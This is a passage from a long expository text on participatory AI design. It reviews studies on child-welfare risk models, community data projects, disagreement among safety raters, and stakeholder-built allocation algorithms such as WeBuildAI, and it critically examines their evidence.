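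Martin and colleagues think involving Black patients would probably have prevented the mistake. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The method has been used in public health, ecology and social work, but their paper proposes it for machine learning without reporting a trial. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes a group that met monthly to apply the method to health algorithms. Its members came from a conference on data and Black lives, and were presumably more comfortable with diagrams than most patients. Simulation can also make a mistaken theory look precise, because its numbers follow from the group's assumptions.

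### Scenarios and role play

Scenario exercises need less training. The organisers write a short, concrete situation with a person, a decision and whatever the system would show. Participants react to it or role-play the caseworker and applicant. The organisers then change one detail and repeat the exercise. This produces a list of the details that changed people's reactions, which can become conditions on how an agency uses the system.

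*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports reactions to a scenario about young mothers. Participants approved of offering the mothers support such as home visits. But they found it threatening to say that such mothers had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and they were wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool.

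A requirement to offer help without quoting a risk score would still let an agency use the model without telling families, which would leave them knowing less. To find out whether people object to the model or only to hearing about it, the organisers could add a scenario in which a mother learns a year later that a model had picked her out.

Magana Arango and Shilton list role play among the methods that participatory AI projects use, but there is little published evidence of what it has changed. Both methods also depend on the organisers' imagination. If the system works properly in every scenario, participants won't say much about what happens when it fails.

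### Families and caseworkers on child-welfare models

Many American child-protection agencies use predictive risk models to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of a report.

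Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops about predictive models with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation of the models, followed by an hour of discussion and 20 minutes for participants to write down ideas for changing the models or the child welfare system. The first discussion question was about an ideal system for protecting children and didn't mention models, which made it easier for participants to propose something other than AI. Two workshops were for parents only, to reduce power imbalances.

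Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed. Many of their objections concerned what the models measure. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. A model uses the same cases as evidence about the parents. The Allegheny tool has a similar problem because it predicts removal, which a court orders. Even perfect predictions would reflect any prejudice in the courts.

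Participants also proposed different tools. Some wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, or to advise mandated reporters, such as teachers, on when not to report suspected abuse. Others wanted to use predictions to direct help to families, though several warned that families avoid help if it brings surveillance. Proposals without AI included smaller caseloads, better training, team decisions, and giving families the money spent on tools, which in Allegheny County included more than $1 million paid to the tool's developers.

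They didn't all agree. One official thought models could reduce individual caseworkers' bias while larger reforms progressed slowly. Some preferred the older paper checklists, but others said caseworkers already manipulate those to get the answer they want.

An agency could have turned many of these points into requirements:

| What participants said | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Case records reflect the agency as well as the family | Include data on the caseworker and the help the family received |
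| Models count only a family's deficits | Record what parents do to keep a child safe |
| Agencies may use a tool for other purposes later | Ban its use in decisions about where to place a child |
| Postcodes and demographics penalise people for their neighbours | Leave both out of the model |
| The money should go to families | Before buying, compare the tool with direct payments of the same cost |

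A requirement isn't right just because participants want it. Stapleton and colleagues cite research suggesting that using demographic data can reduce disparities, so an agency would do well to test the model with and without those data.

The researchers report no change to any tool. They worked independently of the agencies, which left them free to ask whether the models should exist, but they acknowledge that the agencies had no reason to listen.

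For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues worked with an agency and asked families and staff about specific design choices. The researchers traced people's discomfort with algorithms to distrust of the existing system, and suggested more transparency and better communication. People in the later workshops, who could say they didn't want the models at all, asked instead for regulation, evaluation and more control, so the options people were given seem to have shaped their answers.

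Stapleton and colleagues mention one project that affected people stopped. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised to block an algorithm for assessing which children might end up in the juvenile justice system. They blocked it through political opposition rather than a design workshop.

### What people can know before a system exists

Participants at this stage can describe how a decision harms someone. One mother in the workshops had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Her account shows how this harm comes about, but not how often it happens.

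Nobody can measure a system's performance at the framing stage, because there are no outputs yet to compare with what actually happened. Old records, or results from another county's tool, can give a rough idea of its error rates. Data & Society acknowledges that its process doesn't quantify the changes a system causes. Framing is better at finding harms that would remain even if the system worked perfectly, which an accuracy test can't detect.

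It also matters whose experience is missing. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few people who had been in foster care. Their participants could therefore say a great deal about needless investigations but less about being a child the agency failed to protect.

No one should expect this stage to raise trust in the system, either. Participants' opinions didn't change significantly between surveys taken before and after the workshops. That seems reasonable, since they had learned little about how often any model was right. People who leave a framing workshop confident in a system that doesn't exist are trusting the workshop's organisers.

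### How framing goes wrong

Often the objective is fixed before the sessions begin. This usually shows early, when the invitation names a product, the agency has already signed with a supplier, or every question is about features. A simple check is to compare the written problem statements from before and after the sessions. If nothing has changed and the report doesn't explain why the objections failed, the exercise was probably consultation at best. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends an argument log that records each judgement and counter-judgement, which would make such cases easier to spot.

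In other cases people may discuss the objective but can't reject the project. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* suggests that companies ask early on whether an audience needs AI at all. A product team whose jobs depend on the answer has an incentive not to accept a "no". It helps to ask the organisers who has the power to cancel the project and how the budget would be spent instead. If they can't answer, "do not build" isn't a real option. Mushkani and colleagues would give communities a veto, which is the strongest remedy. Agencies have an interest in stopping early too. Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, only after a live pilot.

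Participants' forecasts can also be wrong. Many people in the child-welfare workshops expected the models to entrench or worsen racial bias. Rittenhouse (2026) used the introduction of the Allegheny tool to test its effect and found that, contrary to that expectation, it reduced the county's disparities between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals from home.

But they may have been right to oppose full automation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group GroupLens' summary of its own study, credits the county's workers with reducing disparities in the use of the tool. One worker dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present case. Both findings can be true if the tool did better than unaided workers and workers using the tool did better still. Neither finding shows whether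 models bring families more surveillance and no more support, which was the participants' other fear.

A forecast such as "It will be biased" is too vague to test, and a developer can't work out from it what to build or measure. The facilitator can ask who will be harmed, by which decision and compared with whom, until the group has a more specific forecast, such as "Black families will face more investigations than white families after similar reports". A forecast isn't ready to become a requirement until someone can describe a result that would prove it wrong.

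## Choosing, collecting and labelling data

Suppose the city in the housing example decides to predict how urgently each household needs a home. No database records urgency, so the developers have to choose indicators of it, gather the data, and have people label past applications as urgent or not. People outside the development team can help with all of these steps, but labelling, which usually involves the most people, usually gives them the least say.

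### Choosing indicators

The city can record an indicator accurately and still misinterpret it. Its housing office might log every phone call from an applicant, and a developer might treat frequent calls as a sign of urgency. But a caseworker may know that the most frequent callers have a support worker who rings for them, and an applicant may know that families in the worst trouble have no phone credit. Call frequency is then a poor proxy for need, as spending was in the health-risk tools.

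To find problems like this, developers can show participants a few anonymised records and a plain-language list of the variables they plan to use. For each variable, they ask who records it, for what purpose, and what could change the number while the household's situation stays the same. The last question is the most useful because it prompts participants to name a specific way the indicator could fail. Developers can often test the answer. In this case, they could check whether applicants with support workers call more often than other applicants whom caseworkers judged equally urgent.

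Aid organisations have a similar problem when they decide how many supplies to send to a refugee camp. One way to estimate a camp's population is to count the shelters on a satellite image and multiply by the average number of people per shelter. With 1,000 shelters and five people in each, the estimate is 5,000. If 200 of those shelters are empty or used for storage, better software for counting roofs would not find the error, but someone who works in the camp could know about it and correct the estimate to 4,000.

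*Co-designing algorithms for governance* (2022), a case study by Rianne Dekker and colleagues, follows the development of a tool for estimating camp populations. Knowledge from the field changed the algorithm at several stages, starting with the selection and preparation of the data. The researchers credit co-design with making the choice of data sources more responsible and preventing the tool from reinforcing biases. Co-design also made the estimates easier for users to understand, and users applied their own judgement when interpreting them.

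The researchers write that it is still unclear whether the camps were better served as a result. A better population estimate doesn't help anyone if there are too few supplies to send, so a project like this needs to track deliveries as well as data.

People with local knowledge can also have an interest in the result. A camp's residents know best who sleeps in which tent, but if rations depend on the count, they have a reason to overstate it. Aid workers may have less detailed knowledge and different incentives. It is safer to ask both groups and check a sample of the tents where their answers differ.

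### Collecting data and keeping control of it

Developers can only choose from data that exist, and many languages have very little. Birhane and colleagues describe two communities that created their own data.

Masakhane is an online community that works on language technology for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part in its machine translation work. The work had no entry requirements or fixed roles, so someone could contribute sentences in their own language and later help build a model. Participants voted on meeting agendas and collected, annotated and evaluated the data themselves. They produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality) for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

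In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, over ten days in 2018. This was enough data to build speech recognition and tools such as spell-checkers. From then on, the community had to take explicit steps to keep the recordings from companies. It set up the Māori Data Sovereignty Protocols to govern the use of its data. These require that Māori people build any technology made with the recordings and be its primary beneficiaries.

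The two projects differ most in who can use the results. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could build products with Masakhane's data and tools and return little to the speakers. A company with more computing power could become the main supplier of technology for a language whose speakers did the difficult work without pay. The Māori community avoided this by refusing to share, and Birhane and colleagues count such refusal as a form of participation.

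A community that refuses to share its data has to find engineers and money itself, whereas with open data a student anywhere can find errors or build a tool that nobody in the original group had time for. The community could instead license the data for agreed uses, but then it must be able to detect a breach and afford to act on it. It is also unclear who may refuse to share the data on behalf of everyone else, since some speakers might happily accept a company's free dictation software.

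Both projects clearly meet the strict definition of participation, because the people who supplied the data also made decisions about it. The likely benefit to the system is validity, since speakers can tell when a translation is grammatical but unnatural, or when the recordings leave out a dialect. Birhane and colleagues report what the projects made, but they don't compare systems trained on these data with systems trained on company data.

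### Why raters disagree

Labelling means attaching a judgement to each example, such as "urgent" to a housing application or "harmful" to a chatbot's answer. Some labels come from past official decisions, which can carry old biases into a new model, as they did in Amsterdam's Smart Check. Others come from raters, who are often paid online workers. Companies also collect preference data for tuning language models by asking raters which of two answers is better.

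Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. In other cases they understand the task but hold different views. Better instructions and attention checks reduce the first kind of disagreement, but removing the second kind means discarding some raters' views.

It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether a rater sincerely disagrees with others or has made an error. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations in *DICES Dataset*. In one part of it, they dropped 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The rules are sensible, but a rater who honestly thought every conversation was safe would look just like one who wasn't reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from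 error needs more work.

The wording of the question also affects the labels people give. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), raters judged AI-generated images twice, first for how harmful they found the image themselves and then for how harmful others would find it. Differences between demographic groups were smaller on the second question. Some apparent disagreement about harm may therefore arise because raters differ on whose harm to consider.

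Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses it to compare several datasets. Agreement was low on both a large collection of toxicity ratings (0.27) and DICES (0.24). But demographics, especially age, were strongly related to the toxicity ratings and only weakly to the DICES ratings. Low agreement therefore does not by itself show that social groups disagree with each other.

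According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. But data on values is expensive to collect, and demographics remain a useful proxy. This supports recruiting a wide range of raters, but does little to justify treating one young woman's rating as the view of young women in general.

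### What happens to a minority's labels

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In group A, 8 of 80 raters (10%) flag it, and in group B, 14 of 20 (70%) do. Since only 22% of all raters flagged the answer, the developer labels it safe by majority vote. Anyone who sees only that label can't tell that most of group B objected.

| How the developer counts | Result | Verdict |
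|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 100 raters | 22% flag it | Safe |
| Report by group | 10% of A and 70% of B flag it | None until someone sets a rule |
| Jury with half its seats for each group | 40% expected to flag it | Safe |
| Jury with three quarters of its seats for group B | 55% expected to flag it | Harmful |

Equal representation does not change the verdict in this case. The expected share of flags passes half only if group B has more than two thirds of the seats. There is a good case for giving group B most of the seats when the answer is an insult aimed at the group, because its members know more about the harm, but not when the answer is a joke about the weather.

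Reporting by group preserves the most information, but it postpones the decision. The developer could send an answer for review whenever most members of any one group object, which would protect group B here. With dozens of small groups, however, some would object to almost any answer by chance, and reviewers would have too much to read.

Majority voting can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 out of 1, where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 once the evaluation properly counted labels from outside the majority. The classifier was good at predicting the majority's opinion, which is a narrower skill than detecting toxic comments.

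Gordon and colleagues propose a way of choosing explicitly whose judgement a classifier follows:

1. Raters label a set of comments, and the developers keep each rater's labels separate.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment, much as a film site predicts what a viewer will like.
3. The person using the classifier allots jury seats, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
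4. For each new comment, the software draws many juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors implied by the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

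The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. Unlike real jurors, these jurors never meet, hear an argument or learn that they have served. The moderators hold the power because they allocate the seats. If only a few non-binary people labelled the original data, their predicted opinions will stand in for all non-binary people on every jury.

### From DICES to trained models

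DICES, released in 2023, made disagreement much easier to study because it has far more ratings per item than most labelling tasks, which use three to five raters. In the invented example, about a third of five-person panels would include nobody from group B. In the smaller part of DICES, 104 American raters (after exclusions) each judged the same 350 conversations. The larger part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

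Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their verdicts differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd judged them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. So a more diverse crowd did not produce a more cautious verdict, at least by majority vote. DICES was also a limited test of disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026), a later benchmark of human judgements about AI harm, points out that the DICES researchers did not systematically look for cases likely to divide people.

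Rastogi and colleagues did look for them. They selected 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, favouring images on which earlier raters had disagreed. They then recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, each defined by a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity.

The average differences between groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability was 55% for women compared with men, and barely above 50% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Combinations of categories sometimes mattered more than single categories. Young Black raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while for young raters as a whole the ratio was close to 1.

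Modest average differences between groups of raters can still change whether a particular image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group's panels would usually flag but panels of other raters would pass. They found 24 to 28 such images for each of the Black, Latino and South Asian groups, or roughly 5 to 6% of the 450 images chosen for possible bias. The rate is probably lower for ordinary images, because the researchers selected images that divide people.

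The researchers also compared the whole pool with raters trained in safety policy and with two automated safety classifiers. The trained raters and both classifiers missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful, but did better on sexually explicit ones. This is good evidence that the usual checks miss this kind of harm. The researchers had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether those raters missed the images because of their training or their backgrounds.

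In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

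Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white raters', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. Neither ethnicity nor politics significantly affected toxicity ratings. A developer who recruited raters for political balance would have changed the emotional awareness scores but probably had little effect on the toxicity scores.

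The researchers then fine-tuned versions of seven small language models without the usual safety restrictions. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced responses that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 0.05 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and also about 0.05 higher with white raters' judgements than with Black raters'.

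Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses, so the result may only show that white raters' idea of emotional awareness is closest to how GPT-4o-mini scores it, not that they give better feedback. Two experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them, but that is too small a sample to settle whether the scoring favours one group.

How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning. Averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and picking one rater at random by 0.146. Keeping only responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

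Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, with a reduction 53% larger than from majority voting. This difference may partly reflect the amount of data, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels to learn from, while requiring unanimity discards most of the data. The amount of data can't explain everything, since averaging leaves one label per response and still did much better than majority voting. But averaging hides who disagreed as completely as voting does, so its success casts doubt on the claim that disagreement itself must be preserved.

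The number of raters may explain part of the gap. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting then becomes much like picking a rater at random, whereas an average uses all three answers. Majority voting and random picking did score nearly the same. The experiment is a strong argument against majority voting with three raters and a fine scale, but the result might be different with a hundred raters.

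### What it costs in privacy and consistency

These methods can improve validity, because the labels come closer to what people think, and fairness, because a small group's objections stay visible. They may also reduce privacy, because developers have to ask raters for their age, gender, ethnicity and perhaps politics to report results by group. In DICES, raters signed a consent form, described themselves and could decline any question. But the image study had only about 21 raters in each of its 30 groups. If a dataset also listed each rater's job and home town, readers could easily identify some of them.

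Jury models raise another problem because they predict what a particular person would say about material they have never seen. Someone who agreed to label insults may not want a company to estimate their opinion of a religious joke. Publishing only group totals would protect raters better, but then nobody outside the company could build or check such a model.

Labels may also become less consistent. In the invented example, a five-person panel drawn only from group A would call the answer harmful about 1% of the time, and a panel from only group B would do so about 84% of the time. A company that always hires similar raters will get consistent labels, and mixing the panels will make the labels vary more. Some of the original consistency was false, because it came from asking similar people. But a developer still needs a rule that gives similar answers similar labels.

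More raters would help, but they are expensive. A DICES conversation took a rater about two minutes, so 104 ratings take about three and a half hours of work. The image study collected only about 32 ratings per image across 30 groups, or roughly one per group. If a developer blocked every image that any group objected to, a single rater could get an image blocked. A reasonable compromise is to start with a small mixed panel and add raters when its members disagree.

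### Is labelling participation?

The fine-tuning results show that labels influence a system. Raters, like voters, choose among options they didn't write, so one could fairly argue that they participate in the same way. But unlike voters, raters often don't know what their choices will decide or how they will be counted.

DICES raters answered a fixed set of questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. They could choose "other" if a conversation was unsafe for a different reason, but they could not change the categories. Raters in the image study left 5,372 comments, which might have revealed a badly defined category, but the researchers had no obligation to change it. Ali and colleagues told their raters that the responses would help train future models. The raters had no part in deciding whether their responses would be averaged or combined by majority vote,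 a choice that made a large difference to those models.

Birhane and colleagues warn against confusing participation with labour, and they seem right about labelling. Raters who can't change the categories or see how developers use their labels are supplying data, like the workers who checked pictures for ImageNet. Recruiting a diverse group changes whose opinions the developer collects, but the developer still makes every decision.

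Other projects give labellers a larger role. Magana Arango and Shilton mention Project Dorian, in which first responders labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and then assessed a classifier's accuracy in real time. They could see how their labels affected the classifier and where it failed. Masakhane's annotators could also help to set the direction of the research, which makes their labelling part of a participatory project even though the task itself may look like ordinary labelling.

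The housing department could get some of this benefit from a pilot. Twenty applicants and caseworkers might label 50 old applications as urgent or not, then meet to discuss the ones they disagreed on. They might ask for a category for families who are safe today but will lose their home within three months. The developers would either add it or explain in writing why not, and would show the group how they planned to combine the labels. The pilot is best run before the main labelling starts, because changing the categories later would mean relabelling finished files.

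## Building and tuning a predictive model with stakeholders

Once the city has its labels, the developers can train a model, but they must still decide which facts about a household it uses, how to weigh a damp flat against a long wait, and what minimum score prompts a caseworker to open the file. Developers usually make these choices alone, even in most of the projects in Mushkani's atlas. In one well-documented case, at a food charity, outsiders shared in these choices.

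### A charity that didn't know what was fair

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, one of its dispatchers picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose organisations they had used recently, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations, although nobody had planned this.

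*WeBuildAI* describes a year-long project in which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm for a food donation charity with the people involved. The charity wanted the algorithm to recommend recipients, to save work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but favours neighbourhoods that need it less. The project started with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

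The researchers took the factors from earlier interviews about fair allocation, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. There were eight:

- travel time
- the number of people the organisation serves
- income, poverty and access to fresh food in its neighbourhood (three factors)
- the time since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
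- whether the food is a common type, such as bread

Participants suggested the factors, but the researchers chose the final list. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have used them to guess clients' race or age.

Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions about random pairs of recipients. A typical question might be whether to send food to a pantry ten minutes away in a better-off area or one 25 minutes away in a poor area.

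### Learning one person's priorities

People don't answer such questions consistently, so the researchers used a random utility model. It assumes that a person has a typical utility for each option, meaning roughly how much good they think it would do, and that their judgement on any one occasion varies around it. In WeBuildAI, the typical utility is a weighted sum:

typical utility = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

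Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and +3 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 has a utility of −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. A distant pantry with a travel time of 0.5 and poverty of 0.6 has a utility of −1.0 + 1.8 = 0.8, so the volunteer slightly prefers it. The researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes that judgements vary along a bell curve. If the standard deviation for each option is 1, the volunteer picks the distant pantry about 58% of the time. If its poverty score were 0.9 instead, the share would rise to 80%.

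Nobody knows the weights at the start. A computer adjusts them separately for each participant until the model predicts that person's answers as well as it can.

The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted better, probably because each person had answered so few questions. It is also easier to explain. However, several participants preferred medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, and a single weight for size can't represent that preference.

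In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. This exposed some contradictions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. Afterwards, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

Finally, the researchers showed each person graphs of the two models and the cases where the models disagreed. They did not reveal which model was which. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the model learned from their answers and five chose the one based on their written rules.

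The researchers had also asked participants 50 new questions to test the models. For the 14 participants with results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rules predicted 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. For the volunteer at 56%, the written rules scored 80%. With only 50 questions, any individual's score could easily be off by ten percentage points.

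People may have good reason to prefer a less accurate model of their own decisions, because a model that predicts someone perfectly also reproduces their lapses. The director of a shelter, for example, chose his written rules, which were 76% accurate, over a learned model that was 90% accurate. He thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

The method used to elicit people's preferences can also change the resulting model. One staff member's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short journeys, because comparing pairs made her think about daily operations. She decided that the model based on her choices was more realistic. Neither she nor the researchers would have noticed the difference if they had used only one method.

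### Combining the models by vote

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. If there are m options, a voter gives m − k points to the option in position k, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose there are two voters:

| Voter's ranking | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter, pantry, club | 2 | 1 | 0 |
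| Pantry, club, shelter | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The pantry wins because one voter ranks it first and the other ranks it second. If the ranking with the shelter first counted three times, the shelter would win with 6 points, ahead of the pantry with 5 and the club with 1.

The researchers therefore asked participants how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers divided each share equally within its group, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation had 3.

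Participants reasoned that staff run the operation and know the most about it. This is sensible, but people who had just gained a say over the algorithm gave almost half of it back to the organisation that already had control. This transfer also affected the outcome, because staff put more weight than the others did on travel time and the date of the last donation.

The finished tool showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher made the final choice. The stakeholders' involvement would probably count as "collaboration" in the *Participatory AI Framework*, a scale first published in a paper on humanitarian work and later listed in an OECD catalogue. At that level, outsiders question a model and shape the features it uses. Labelling data counts as "contribution", a lower level. "Co-design", the top level, would also have involved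 all the groups in discussing the problem itself.

### How the algorithm compared with dispatchers

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what dispatchers had actually done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index: 0 is equal shares, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
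| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Journeys got slightly shorter under the fairer distribution, although the charity had worried they would get longer. Dispatchers choosing from memory were presumably missing recipients that were both closer and needier. A trade-off between need and distance may still appear once these easy improvements have been made.

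This is good evidence that the algorithm would do better than overworked dispatchers, but not that participation made it better. The researchers didn't compare it with a rule they could have written themselves, such as sending food to the nearest poor neighbourhood that had received nothing for a month. That rule might also have done better than the dispatchers. They tested choosing recipients at random, which gave a Gini index of 32, so equal shares alone are easy to achieve. Old records also can't show whether the new recipients would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up to deliver it. The researchers planned to test the system in the field next.

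### What participants thought, and who was missing

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the charity. Eight came to see the charity more favourably, in some cases because they had learned how hard the decisions were. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models performed.

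Their reasons varied in quality. A donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but his trust in them doesn't show that the algorithm is fair. Another volunteer noticed that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, and she trusted the charity less as a result, though she still trusted the algorithm. Her reaction is more useful because it was based on what she had learned about other people's priorities. The team that built the system collected all of these answers in interviews, which don't show whether the trust was deserved.

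Staff had assumed from complaints that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but they also learned that some volunteers gave need just as much weight. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one staff member said of the complaints.

Only 15 of the 23 participants finished. The others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, but the final algorithm still used all 23 participants' models. About a third of the models therefore voted on behalf of people who had never checked whether their model represented them, including four of the six donors.

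All but one of the participants were white. The researchers had recruited through the charity's email list and taken whoever volunteered, while trying to include a range of organisations. The clients who eat the food didn't take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought clients knew too little about how the food reached them to judge the effects on everyone else. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Those staff could probably judge which neighbourhoods were poorest, but a client might have raised something outside the eight factors, such as whether anyone could cook the food without an oven.

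Participants might also game the model by giving false answers. Lee and colleagues argue that they could hardly gain by this, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, but that seems too confident. A pantry that serves 500 people doesn't need to predict any particular decision to benefit from a rule favouring large organisations. One pantry with three votes in 100 wouldn't achieve much, but several acting together might.

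### Letting developers translate

In most projects that consult people about a model, developers listen and then decide what to change, rather than letting participants set the model's weights. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) sets out a five-step procedure for this approach: find out what the people concerned value, build prototypes, agree with the community on how to test them, revise them after feedback, and evaluate the result. The evaluation covers the algorithm's accuracy, whether people accept it, and how it affects the community.

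They tried the procedure on Wikipedia, where volunteers form groups called WikiProjects to improve articles on a topic. Many of these groups were short of members, so the researchers built a tool to recommend new editors for organisers to invite. They asked members of active groups what they wanted, and 59 people from 17 groups replied. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep beginners. Some organisers also doubted that an editor who chatted with existing members was really interested in the topic. They did not want software to send invitations for them.

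The developers turned these views into design choices:

- The tool only made recommendations, and organisers sent the invitations.
- It ranked beginners and experienced editors separately, so that beginners wouldn't end up at the bottom of every list.
- It started with four algorithms. Two looked for editors with matching interests, and two looked for connections to current members, such as messages to them or edits to the same articles.

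The developers included algorithms based on connections despite the organisers' doubts, because earlier research had found that newcomers with social ties also did well. One advantage of having developers translate is that they can use evidence that contradicts what participants believe. The organisers' reactions still changed the tool. After the first batch, the developers withdrew the algorithm that counted messages to current members and one of the two interest-based algorithms, because some organisers found the reasoning behind them confusing. They later brought back the interest-based one with a new explanation. Organisers also pointed out that some recommended editors had been blocked or warned for vandalism, so the developers added a filter.

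Over six months, the tool made 385 recommendations and organisers sent 100 invitations. They invited 47% of the people recommended by the simplest algorithm, which counted recent edits on the group's topic, and between 16% and 28% of those recommended by the other three. This shows which recommendations organisers liked, but it doesn't show that the simplest algorithm found the best recruits, because organisers had already said that they valued matching interests.

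The effect on editing is more informative. Among suitable and fairly experienced newcomers, those who received no message cut their editing on the topic by 62% over the observation period, while those whom organisers invited cut theirs by only 19%. Organisers' invitations made no detectable difference to beginners, and standard invitations from the researchers made none to either group. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that organisers may simply have picked the keenest people.

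The researchers took newcomers' views from earlier studies, so newcomers had no direct part in the first step. The developers also had to guess how to turn a comment into code. Zhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with explaining algorithms well enough for people to criticise them and combining the views of many people who disagree. WeBuildAI's weights and votes offer one way to turn people's views into code and combine them, but it used only eight factors that anyone can understand, and participants couldn't sensibly set weights for hundreds.

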